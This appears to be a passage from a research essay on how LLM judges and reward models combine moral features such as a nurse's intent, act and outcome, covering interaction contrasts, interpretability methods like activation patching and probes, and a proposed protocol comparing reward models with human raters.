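A source's good record had less effect on Claude Opus 4.7's judgments when the reports came from separate observations, and more effect on Grok 4.3's. Neither feature had a noticeable effect on Qwen3.8-27B's judgments, so its near-zero interaction is not evidence that it adds the two. It still identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, so a model may also identify a nurse's intent perfectly without using it in a verdict.

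Like win rates, these percentages can exaggerate an interaction or create one. If the Claude figure is the difference between two effects, a good record raised the rate at which the model chose the answer by about 43 points when the reports shared an observation and by 5 points when they did not. If the model chose the answer 10% of the time when the record was poor and the observation shared, a good record would raise the log-odds by 2.3 with a shared observation and by 0.4 with separate ones. If that rate was 20% instead, the increases would be 1.9 and 1.6, and most of the interaction in the percentages would come from the ceiling at 100%.

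### Does a good linear fit mean that a judge adds?

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, studied 21 LLM judges using 50,013 pairs of responses. The judges picked the better response in each pair and separately compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. The researchers then predicted each judge's overall choice with the equation

P(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

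Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is the attribute's weight, and b accounts for a general tendency to choose A.

The equation predicted about 82% of the verdicts on pairs not used to fit it. This makes it a useful summary, but Cao and colleagues note that the judges may not combine attributes linearly.

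A nonadditive judge can produce a similar figure, as the earlier crossover table shows. In that table, following the protocol raised the kind nurse's score but lowered the malicious nurse's. The four cases form six pairs, and an additive equation that gives a large weight to good intent and a small one to following the protocol gets five of them right, or 83%. It fails only when both nurses are malicious. The equation looks successful because intent decides four of the six pairs.

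The missing 18% doesn't prove that the real judges use interactions either, because they may respond to attributes outside the list or their answers may be noisy. The equation also uses only the direction of each difference, so a slight advantage in clarity counts as much as a large one. To test whether judges add the attributes together, researchers would need to hold the other attributes fixed and see whether improving clarity has the same effect at every level of correctness.

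The study provides good evidence that judges weigh attributes differently. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons to which both gave consistent answers. When two judges agreed on every such comparison, with a minimum of 20 comparisons, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The weights fitted to each half of a judge's data were similar, but the weights differed between judges. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

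In Anderson's terms, the judges shared much of their valuation but differed in integration. Developers who use an LLM judge to label training data are therefore choosing a set of weights, even if unintentionally. But the 87 attributes describe response quality, so we can't infer from these weights how the judges would weigh a nurse's motive against a patient's injury.

### How much can wording change a verdict?

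The order of the text alone can have a large effect on a model's choices. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the order of two conflicting reports but kept the stated times of the events the same, Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 43.7 points. In a later test on all 500 scenarios, adding irrelevant text about as long as their evidence summaries cut the order effect from 41.8 points to 16.0 in that model, but raised it from 16.7 to 34.9 in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

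LLM judges are also sensitive to the order of responses. Cao and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and kept only the attribute comparisons that gave the same result both times. When two judges chose different winners, their agreement on attributes was 85.9% with this check and 69.5% without it. The check also removed so much data that both judges had usable answers for only 22% of the attribute comparisons in these cases.

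The instructions before a question also affect a model's judgments. Nie and colleagues added 25 descriptions of imaginary people, such as a liberal activist, to prompts for an older GPT-3.5 model. Its agreement with human judgments on the moral stories ranged from 18.5% to 37.1%, depending on the description. Adding "James is a consequentialist" raised agreement by about eight points compared with the plain prompt.

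Some changes to a prompt have no effect. Almeida and colleagues tested newer models and found that reversing the answer options did not reliably change the moral values the models reported, although an earlier GPT-3 model had called itself conservative or liberal depending on the order of the options. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced "decide randomly" with phrases such as "flip a coin", the models still preferred a random choice. However, the models were less likely to say that the patient was "at fault" for missing out on the kidney than that the patient was "responsible", while people answered the two wordings similarly.

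Yes-or-no questions can create an interaction between intent and outcome in a model's answers even when the model simply adds their effects. Suppose bad intent and a bad outcome each add two points of blame. If the model answers yes to a mild question, such as "Is the nurse partly to blame?", when the total reaches 1, either factor is enough for a yes. If a strong question, such as "Is the nurse entirely to blame?", gets a yes only when the total reaches 3, both factors must be present.

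| Case | Total blame | Mild question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good intent, good outcome | 0 | No | No |
| Bad intent, good outcome | 2 | Yes | No |
| Good intent, bad outcome | 2 | Yes | No |
| Bad intent, bad outcome | 4 | Yes | Yes |

With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the interaction contrast is −1 for the mild question and 1 for the strong one. It looks as if either fault is enough for blame in the first case and both are required in the second, even though the model adds the faults in the same way both times. This problem is worse for language models than for groups of people, because people's thresholds differ, while a model often gives the same answer on every run.

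Wording that affects some cells more than others, like the stern language discussed earlier, can also create an interaction. Even a large interaction can be misleading when it comes from a few scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found a large interaction between the quality of evidence and its independence in a small pilot, but it did not reappear in 300 new scenarios in any of the five Qwen models that gave enough valid answers to test.

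Rerunning identical requests on three Qwen models changed only 0.4% to 1.4% of the decisions, far fewer than reordering the reports or adding irrelevant text did, so repeating the same prompt would not reveal this kind of problem. An interaction of a few points is therefore weak evidence about a combination rule unless it also appears with different wordings and in different stories.

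## Where inside a reward model are the features combined?

The last step in an ordinary reward model is a weighted sum, which can't make the effect of one feature depend on another, so any interaction between intent and outcome in the score must come from an earlier part of the network. Researchers need access to the network's weights to look for it in the hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. No published study appears to have done this for intent, act and outcome, but several have used the necessary methods on other features.

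### Why a linear output doesn't make the rule additive

Write h for the final hidden state at the last token, w for the output weights and b for a constant. The score is

r = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, builds a set of tools for studying reward models on this formula. In one of the models Nadaf examines, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, h contains 4,096 numbers.

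The score is additive in those 4,096 numbers, but each of them can depend on the whole text. If h were always the sum of one vector for the intent and another for the outcome, the score would also be additive in intent and outcome. But the network is nonlinear, so the effect of the intent on h can depend on the outcome.

A toy network shows how they can combine. Let x₁ be 1 if the nurse's intent is bad and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for the outcome. A rectified unit passes on its input when the input is positive and gives zero otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses one such unit to detect a conjunction:

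u = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The unit outputs 1 when both features are bad and 0 otherwise. Suppose the final hidden state is (x₁, x₂, u) and the score is 6 − 6x₁ − 4x₂ + cu.

| Case | Hidden state | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 4 | Score if c = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means to help, patient recovers | (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Means to help, patient is injured | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Means harm, patient recovers | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
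| Means harm, patient is injured | (1, 1, 1) | −4 | 0 | −10 |

These scores match those of the three invented reward models that differed only in their fourth cell. All three have a linear output layer, but only the first is additive. The first also computes the conjunction, but its output weight for u is zero.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* proves that when few features are present at once, a layer can compute the conjunctions of all pairs of features with far fewer units than there are pairs, because each unit contributes to many conjunctions. A reward model may therefore have no single "malicious injury" unit, so researchers should look for a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers in the hidden state.

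Hidden states can contain an interaction even if the training data do not. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on artificial languages, including some in which a word's form and its grammatical class had purely additive effects. Purely linear networks cannot form an interaction, but networks with rectified units formed a detectable one in 45% of runs on the additive languages, against the 5% expected by chance. It was tiny, with a median of about 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks.

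### The interaction as a direction

Substituting w·h + b for each score in the interaction contrast gives

D = r(1,1) − r(1,2) − r(2,1) + r(2,2)
= w·[h(1,1) − h(1,2) − h(2,1) + h(2,2)]

The constant b cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice. If Δ denotes the vector in brackets, then D = w·Δ for any four texts. In the toy network, Δ is (0, 0, 1), so D equals c.

The same step works for a three-way interaction, which takes eight cells, and for the difference between two opposite verdicts on a case. A researcher would calculate Δ for "The nurse acted acceptably" and for "The nurse acted wrongly", then subtract one from the other.

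The researcher could look for a direction that represents the interaction by calculating Δ for many stories, averaging the results to reduce the influence of wording, and checking whether the average direction also fits new stories. The researcher then has to compare this direction with w, because only the part of Δ along w affects the score. If w has length 1 and Δ has length 10 but lies at 84 degrees to w, D is only about 1. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a large interaction in the hidden states could leave the scores almost additive.

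Such directions exist in language models. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) independently changed the two colors in pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", then separated the hidden states into an individual effect for each color and an interaction between them. Measured by squared length, the interaction made up 9% to 22% of the total at an early layer of three small models and 49% to 82% at a middle layer. In a grammar task, it stayed below 10%. In a related test, a single direction found with one set of names captured 80% to 89% of the interaction for new names.

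However, the same edit along this direction had opposite effects on one model's choices in two kinds of prompt. The effect of a middle-layer direction depends on what later layers do with it. This problem doesn't arise at the final layer of a reward model, because w is the same for every text.

### Tracing it back through the layers

Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the state at each token. Because both blocks add their output to a running total, Nadaf splits the score into one contribution from each block, and the interaction splits the same way. The split treats the final normalization step as part of w. That step rescales each state according to its size, which can differ between cells, so normalization can itself create some interaction.

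A block's contribution shows where the interaction enters the score, which may be long after the features were first combined, because a late block could copy a conjunction that an earlier block computed. Finding where they were first combined requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which the researcher copies part of the network's internal state from one text into the processing of another and measures how the score changes.

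Nadaf compared the two approaches by swapping each block's output between a preferred and a rejected response. For one pair about helpfulness, the Skywork model's last feed-forward block made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but swapping the first feed-forward block had the largest effect, 30.31 points. Across three pairs, the rank correlation between contributions and swap effects averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Three pairs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they show that a large contribution doesn't imply a large causal effect.

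An interaction calls for a more specific swap. At a chosen layer, the researcher would replace the state for the malicious nurse who injures a patient with the state that simple addition predicts from the other three cells:

h(help, injured) + h(harm, recovers) − h(help, recovers)

The remaining layers then run as usual. If the interaction in the score disappears, it depended on a combination already present at that layer. If it remains, later layers can produce it from the separate features.

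In the toy network, the prediction before the rectified unit is (0, 1) + (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 1). This equals the actual state, so swapping in the prediction changes nothing. After the unit, the prediction is (1, 1, 0), but the actual state is (1, 1, 1). With c = −6, the swap raises the score from −10 to −4 and removes the interaction, so the features must combine at the unit.

In a real reward model, the four texts would need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Swapping only the last token's state avoids this requirement, but later layers could still read the original features from earlier tokens. The predicted state may be unlike any the network normally produces, so researchers should try swapping in real states from the other cells as well.

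### Identity cues in language models

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) came closest to this kind of test by measuring how two features combine in both behavior and hidden states. The researchers gave five language models conversations in which the user hinted at a race, gender or age, such as by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. Each conversation ended with a request for five movies and had a neutral version on the same topics. The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended movies differed from those in the neutral version, and what share of the movies GPT-4o associated with the hinted identity.

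Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was white changed them in none. To find the layers involved, Yan and colleagues copied the last token's state from the conversation with the hint into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved toward those of the hinted conversation.

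Conversations with two kinds of hint contained two hints of each kind. The comparison conversations replaced one kind with neutral filler and kept both hints of the other. In the three models analyzed this way, the shift in plots with both kinds of hint was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the shifts with each kind alone.

Part of this shortfall may arise because two lists of movies can differ for reasons unrelated to identity, and adding two distances counts that variation twice. The shares of identity-associated movies were much closer to additive. For the first identity in each pair, the interaction contrast averaged −0.0007, and none of 90 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. For the second identity, three of 90 tests were significant after correction.

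Comparing particular identities revealed a significant interaction in only 12 of 405 contrasts after correction. In Llama-3-8B, for example, changing the hints from white to Black raised the share of movies associated with any race by 26 percentage points when the other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 when they suggested a man.

To study the hidden states, Yan and colleagues subtracted the neutral state from each hinted state. This gave one vector for each kind of hint alone, v_A and v_B, and one for both together, v_AB. They then looked for the weights that made this approximation as close as possible:

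v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B

Exact addition would make both weights 1. The weights for race and gender in Llama-3-8B averaged 0.84 and 0.80. The measure of fit was 1 minus the ratio of the unexplained part's length to the length of v_AB. It averaged 0.65 over all models and pairs of identities, with a range of 0.58 to 0.70. Using only the better of the two single-hint vectors gave a fit of 0.44, and using vectors from a different conversation gave about 0.10. The models clearly kept both hints, but adding the hints' directions only partly reconstructed the joint direction.

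The unexplained part was about 35% as long as the joint vector, or roughly an eighth of its squared length. It doesn't measure interaction directly, because the fitted weights could account for some of the departure from addition. The interaction contrast, v_AB − v_A − v_B, fixes both weights at 1. Fitted weights below 1 would be consistent with averaging, but they could also reflect noise, since anything peculiar to the neutral conversation affects v_AB once and the sum of v_A and v_B twice.

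Subtracting a cue's average direction while the model wrote its answer changed its behavior. In Mistral-7B, subtracting the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated movies by 17 points and left the share of race-associated movies almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the race direction lowered the share of race-associated movies by 13 points, but also lowered the share of age-associated movies by 10. These edits subtracted four or five times the amount needed to remove the direction exactly, and exact removal had weaker effects.

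Yan and colleagues leave open whether the departure from addition arises in the unexplained part of the hidden state, in later processing, or in both. After computing its hidden state, a language model still has to produce word probabilities and choose five titles, whereas a reward model only takes a weighted sum of its final hidden state. In a reward model, w·Δ would therefore account for the whole interaction in the score.

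### Reward models with readable features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set, many of which people can interpret. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made one part of a reward model called SARM. They cut a Llama-3 language model off at its middle layer, converted the last token's state into features, and trained a final layer to give each feature a weight. The score is

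r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where each z is the strength of one feature. A feature for ethical considerations received a positive weight, and one for harmful actions and advice received a negative weight. The largest version scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size, so the readable design did not cost accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and stayed largely unchanged for other responses. The formula guarantees that changing a weight changes the score wherever the feature is active, so the result shows only that this feature was active mainly on the responses the researchers wanted to affect.

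Like an ordinary output layer, SARM's formula isn't necessarily additive in intent and outcome, because one of its features could respond only to malicious injuries. The model also keeps only the strongest features, about 190 of 65,000 in the largest version, and sets the rest to zero. Adding a sentence about malice could therefore cause a weaker feature to be set to zero, which would also create an interaction. SARM's advantage is that researchers could calculate the interaction contrast for each z, multiply it by the feature's weight, and see which features account for D. Zhang and colleagues did not test combinations of features in this way.

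Adding a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model is less reliable for this purpose because the autoencoder leaves out part of the hidden state. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 autoencoders on pairs of phrases such as comforting and mocking a crying child. When the prompt ended in "morally", 13 of them captured the difference between the two phrases worse than if they had registered no difference. Without that word, the autoencoders captured 10% to 49% of the difference. An interaction is a difference between two such differences, so the autoencoders could easily miss it.

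Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied an autoencoder to an ordinary reward model and found 32 features related to safety. They used these features to choose which training labels to reverse or which examples to delete, then trained new reward models. Reversing a small share of labels made the new models much worse at judging safety. The features can therefore identify influential training examples, but editing the features inside the original model would test more directly whether its score depends on them.

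### How fine-tuning changes judgments of intention

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked inside three language models for the source of the pattern in Knobe's chairman story, where harmful side effects seem more intentional than helpful ones. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally an agent had caused a side effect in each of 80 scenarios. The side effect was harmful in half of the scenarios and helpful in the other half. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for harm.

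| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After swapping in one layer's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study of 22 people, the gap was 3.15. After fine-tuning, the models' hidden states also differed more between harmful and helpful scenarios, especially in the middle and later layers.

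For the last column, Raimondi and colleagues ran each scenario through the original model, copied its state at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. They repeated this for every layer, and the table gives the smallest gap. Each swap removes the effect of all the changes that fine-tuning made up to that layer, so the result doesn't show that a single layer contains the bias. A gap of zero could also mean that the combined model had stopped responding properly to the scenarios. Its average accuracy on four general benchmarks was only 0.2 to 1.5 points below the fine-tuned model's, which suggests that its general abilities were largely intact but doesn't directly test its moral judgment.

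The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make the outcome affect a model's judgment of intent, but it does not vary intent and outcome separately or show how a model combines them in a verdict. The same swap could help show this in a reward model, which normally has the same layer structure as the language model it came from. If replacing the reward model's early layers with the original language model's removed the interaction between intent and outcome, preference training had probably changed those layers in a way the interaction depends on. If the interaction remained, the original early layers would be enough to support it. Researchers would have to check that the combined model still ranked ordinary responses sensibly.

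### Does the score use what a probe finds?

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a feature from hidden states. It might identify the nurse's intent perfectly even in a reward model whose score doesn't depend on it. In the toy network with c = 0, for example, a probe can read the conjunction from the third number of the hidden state, but that number has no weight in the score.

Liga and colleagues found a similar gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information the model uses. In 14 language models, they identified ten attention heads, components of the attention blocks, that strongly affected moral answers. Using the output of these heads, a probe correctly classified phrases as concerning morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The probe was equally accurate with ten heads chosen at random.

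Interventions separated the two groups. On scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing the output of the ten important heads reduced the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while removing the output of ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. Liga and colleagues also removed a direction associated with moral words in eight of the models. In seven, this weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11% and had a smaller effect or none on other kinds of phrase. The models used the information about the kind of norm, but only a little.

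For the nurse cases, a researcher could remove the direction that a probe finds for intent, score the texts again, and compare the change with the effect of removing a random direction. Removing the average Δ would test the interaction in the same way. That result might be hard to interpret, because Houghton and colleagues found that in six pretrained language models the interaction between a word and its grammatical class overlapped with the separate effects of both. If the same is true of intent and outcome, removing their interaction would also remove part of their separate effects.

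If researchers removed a direction that carries intent and the reward model's score stayed the same, that would be weaker evidence than a change in the score. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that probes could identify harmful requests in 12 language models, but two ways of reading the same layer gave directions 73 degrees apart. Removing one direction barely affected detection by the other method. A reward model could likewise keep information about a nurse's intent in several directions. Its score might then stay the same after researchers removed one of them, even if it depended heavily on intent.

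## How would the full test be run on reward models and human raters?

This proposed protocol extends the nurse example to many scenarios, has reward models and people score the same cases, and fits the same rules to both sets of scores. The numbers of scenarios and raters are suggestions, and the sample scores are invented.

### Writing the cases

Each scenario needs 64 descriptions: the 27 complete cases, the 27 that leave out one feature, the nine that mention only one, and a baseline that mentions none ("A nurse gave a patient a drug"). Using about 60 scenarios from different parts of life would keep the result from being specific to hospitals.

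*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) is a good source of scenarios. Crowd workers wrote its 12,000 stories, each with seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, an action that follows the norm and its consequence, and an action that breaks the norm and its consequence. In one story, James wants to wear out his border collie. He either walks her on her leash for an hour, after which she flops on the floor, or lets her run loose, and she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control.

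Researchers could keep James's situation and both of his actions, but they would have to write most of the rest:

- **Intent.** The workers had to give each character a reasonable goal that both actions would achieve. Wearing out a dog is neither kind nor malicious, so it can serve as the middle level. James also needs a kind motive, such as keeping the dog calm for a sick relative's visit, and a malicious one, such as frightening a neighbor.
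- **Act.** A third action has to fall between the other two. James might use a leash that he knows is frayed.
- **Outcome.** Every outcome must be possible after every act. A leashed dog can still jump on someone, and a loose dog can come home tired without bothering anybody. The outcome should also describe what happened to other people, not whether James got what he wanted, because a malicious plan that succeeds is a bad outcome.

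The outcomes need the most work. Emelin and colleagues found that a classifier could tell moral from immoral actions with 98% to 99% accuracy when the only context it had was the consequence. They attribute this to the workers' tendency to give moral actions good consequences and immoral actions bad ones. The workers' rule against describing actions with morally charged words such as "steal" is worth keeping, because it makes a single word less likely to determine the score.

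Before the main study, a separate group of people should rate each sentence on its own to check that the kind motive seems kind and the middle act seems middling. Researchers should decide in advance which ratings would exclude a scenario. Otherwise they could end up keeping scenarios that give the pattern they expect.

### Wording, length and odd combinations

*reWordBench* (2025) reports that small changes that preserve meaning can push a reward model's accuracy well below chance. Each description therefore needs several paraphrases, and four would be a reasonable start. The sentences about intent, act and outcome should also appear in every order, so a complete case has six orders and a case with two features has two. That comes to 904 texts per scenario and about 54,000 in total, fewer than Revel and colleagues scored.

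Leaving out a feature also shortens the text, so a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "The ward had twelve beds that year," can replace the feature. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* checked for length effects in two ways, and both would work here. It used a regression to estimate the result if both texts were equally long, and it repeated a comparison with replacement sentences of matched length.

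Unusual combinations of intent and outcome are harder to handle, because a penalty for an unlikely story looks just like an interaction. For example, a reward model might add intent and outcome but take off a point when a well-meaning nurse injures a patient or a malicious nurse's patient recovers, only because those stories are unusual.

| Case | Adding alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Means to help, patient recovers | 6 | 6 |
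| Means to help, patient is injured | 2 | 1 |
| Means harm, patient recovers | 0 | −1 |
| Means harm, patient is injured | −4 | −4 |

The interaction contrast rises from 0 to 2. A background sentence can make the odd cases more believable, as long as it appears in every case. It could say, for instance, that the patient had once reacted badly to the same drug. Researchers could also adjust for how plausible people find each text. Within one scenario, though, plausibility and the match between intent and outcome are nearly the same variable, so the adjustment might also remove a real interaction. Including some scenarios in which good intentions often end badly, such as emergency surgery, would be safer. If the interaction is just as large there, implausibility probably isn't the cause.

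### Three ways to present a case

| Format | Prompt | Response to score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrated case | "Describe something that happened at work." | The whole case |
| Rival verdicts | The whole case, then "Did the nurse act wrongly?" | Two opposite verdicts, scored separately |
| Assistant's own conduct | A request to an AI assistant that manages drug orders | The assistant's stated reason, its action and the result |

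The narrated version is the simplest because all 27 cases answer the same prompt, so the undetermined prompt term is the same for each. However, the score measures how good the text is as an answer, so a gripping account of a malicious nurse may score higher than a dull account of a kind one.

Subtracting one rival verdict's score from the other's cancels that term. Researchers would need separate pairs of verdicts about wrongness, blame and punishment, because people combine the features differently for each. Like Hosseini and colleagues, they could also ask about responsibility at more than one level, first whether the nurse is responsible for skipping the check and then whether the nurse is responsible for the injury.

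The third format is closest to what reward models do in training, where they score an assistant's behavior. In one version, the assistant writes that it wants to save time, places the order without checking the dose, and reports that the patient recovered. The malicious versions are awkward because an assistant that announces a plan to hurt a patient may read like fiction or a joke. Whether the patient recovers is partly luck, so a reward model that gives a higher score for recovery would reinforce placing the order without checking the dose, along with reporting the recovery.

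The verdicts compare best with studies of human moral judgment, while the assistant's conduct best shows what training would encourage. If a reward model adds intent, act and outcome in one format and applies a veto in another, researchers should report both rules, because averaging them would not accurately describe how the model scores either format.

### Better response or less blame?

Labelers usually choose the better of two responses, and nobody asks them who is to blame. A reward model's score for a story about a nurse may therefore have little to do with blame.

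Even within one dataset, "better" can mean different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied a dataset in which some comparisons favored helpful and honest responses and others favored responses that did not comply with harmful requests. A reward model trained on the combined data is not given the instruction the rater followed for each choice. Siththaranjan et al. call such missing information "hidden context", which also includes the rater's identity.

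This is a serious objection to the narrated format. It has less force against the verdicts, because people judge an answer to "Did the nurse act wrongly?" partly by whether they think it is right. But labelers might prefer a tactful verdict to a harsh one they agree with.

The protocol can measure how much it matters which question people are asked. One group would see the same pairs as the reward model and choose the better response, as labelers do. Another group would rate how much blame the nurse deserves. If the reward model's scores follow the first group's pattern and not the second's, the difference from human blame ratings comes from the question. If they follow neither, the difference in questions can't explain the mismatch. The scores would affect a language model's training in either case, so the reward model's rule matters even if it isn't a rule about blame.

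### Analyzing a score without random error

With human raters, researchers judge whether an interaction is real by comparing it with the variation in repeated ratings. Reward scores barely vary when the same text is scored again, especially with a fixed batch size. An interaction contrast of 0.3 is therefore real for the four texts tested, but it may not appear with other wordings or in other stories.

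The variation has to come from scenarios and paraphrases instead. Researchers would calculate the contrast in each scenario, average it over paraphrases and sentence orders, and treat the 60 averages as the sample. If their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 2.0, the standard error is 2.0/√60, or 0.26, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.3. Four paraphrases in six orders would give 24 versions of each scenario, or 1,440 contrasts in total. Treating these as independent would shrink the standard error to about 0.05, which is far too small because versions of the same scenario have a lot in common.

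New scenarios are worth more than new paraphrases. If the contrast has a variance of σ²ₛ between scenarios and σ²ₚ between paraphrases of one scenario, then with n scenarios and m paraphrases of each,

variance of the mean = σ²ₛ/n + σ²ₚ/(nm)

If the variance is 2.25 between scenarios and 4 between paraphrases of the same scenario, the standard error is 0.23 with 60 scenarios and four paraphrases of each. With ten scenarios and 24 paraphrases of each, it is 0.49, although both designs use 240 texts.

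Each reward model needs its own analysis. On one test of gendered pronouns, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports an average gap of 26.975 points for one reward model and 0.002 for another, mostly because their scales differ. To compare reward models, researchers can divide each model's contrasts by the spread of its 27 averages.

### Predicting new scenarios

A flexible rule can fit almost any table, so a fairer test is to fit each rule on 48 scenarios and use it to predict the other 12. Emelin and colleagues grouped their norms by similarity and put the most unusual ones in a test set. Choosing the 12 scenarios this way would make the test harder than choosing them at random.

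Researchers can use the descriptions with one feature to predict a specific score for the complete case under each rule, without using the complete case's actual score. Suppose that in a new scenario the baseline scores 1, and the texts that mention only the wish to help, only the protocol and only the injury score 4, 2 and −1. Under an adding rule, these features are worth 3, 1 and −2, so the complete case should score 1 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 3. Under an averaging rule that gives equal weight to the initial impression and each feature, the features have values of 7, 3 and −3, so the complete case should score (1 + 7 + 3 − 3)/4 = 2. If the weights are unequal, researchers can estimate them from the 48 training scenarios.

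The average pattern of all 27 cells in the training scenarios, with no rule imposed, gives a rough upper limit on how well any rule could predict new scenarios. If an adding rule predicts them about as well, any interactions that appeared in training were probably specific to those scenarios.

| Rule | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Adding | An interaction keeps the same sign in new scenarios, or mentioning a middling feature weakens the effect of the others |
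| Averaging with fixed weights | Complete cases give lines that aren't parallel, or leaving out a feature doesn't strengthen the others |
| Averaging with unequal weights | Better evidence about intent doesn't weaken the effect of the outcome |
| Multiplying | The lines bend or fail to meet at one point, even with the outcomes spaced by their column means |
| Veto on malice | The act or the outcome still changes the score when the nurse means harm |

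Some of these results depend on the reward scale. A crossover that persists across scenarios would be more convincing, because it would survive any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Tests that omit a feature also depend on what the reward model infers when it is missing, so some versions should state that nobody knows what the nurse intended.

### Giving people the same cases

Three hundred people would be enough to look for groups who use different rules. Each person would rate all 27 complete cases in each of two scenarios and rate ten of those 54 cases a second time, for 64 ratings in total. They would start with practice trials and extreme examples, as in the stamp experiments. Each person in a separate group should read only one case, because the Dubljević team found that ratings departed further from addition when people did not see the other versions.

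The same 300 people would also make pairwise choices, which are closer to a reward model's training data. The 27 cases form 351 pairs, too many for one person to judge in several scenarios. Each person would therefore compare only the four cases that combine the best or worst intent with the best or worst outcome. These form six pairs, and showing each pair in both orders in five scenarios takes 60 choices.

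A forced choice can hide whether a person is indifferent or conflicted, because people might split evenly in either case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* distinguishes indifference, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, from conflict, as when it will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers. In the paper's simulations, learning people's preferences took considerably fewer questions when they could report being undecided. Raters could first choose one case, as a labeler would have to, then say whether they found the two cases equal or could not decide between them.

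Active learning, in which a program picks each question based on earlier answers, could shorten the task, but a fixed set of pairs in random order is safer because the test is meant to find out whether people use interactions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people whose moral preferences were unstable, noisy or more complicated than the program assumed. When the simulated people used interactions that the fitted model lacked and the mismatch was large, active learning did no better than random questions. Repeating some early pairs at the end would show whether a person's judgments had drifted.

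Asking people which features matter to them cannot replace these judgments. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as factuality, and then rated responses from 21 language models. People who gave a quality higher priority did not favor responses that scored higher on a text measure of it, although they did favor models that other people considered strong on it. Likewise, a rater who says that only intentions count may give ratings that depend strongly on whether someone was injured.

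### When the pool adds and nobody does

Pooled choices can mislead in the same way as averaged ratings. Suppose again that half the raters consider only intent and half only outcome. When two cases differ on the feature a rater considers, the rater chooses the better one with log-odds of 4, or 98% of the time. When the cases tie on that feature, the rater guesses.

| Comparison | Intent raters | Outcome raters | Pool | Fitted model |
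|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good over both bad | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Both good over good intent only | 50% | 98% | 74% | 77% |
| Both good over good outcome only | 98% | 50% | 74% | 77% |
| Good intent only over both bad | 98% | 50% | 74% | 77% |
| Good outcome only over both bad | 50% | 98% | 74% | 77% |
| Good intent only over good outcome only | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The last column comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all six pairs with equal weight. Its scores are about 0 when both features are bad, 1.2 when only one is good and 2.4 when both are good. These scores are exactly additive even though no rater combines the two features.

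Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if every response can have its own score, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each response the same average win rate as it has in the data. For example, the case with both features bad wins 26%, 26% and 2% of its comparisons, an average of 18%. The fitted model predicts 23%, 23% and 8%, which also average 18%. The fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count voting rule does. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this holds for preference data with hidden context.

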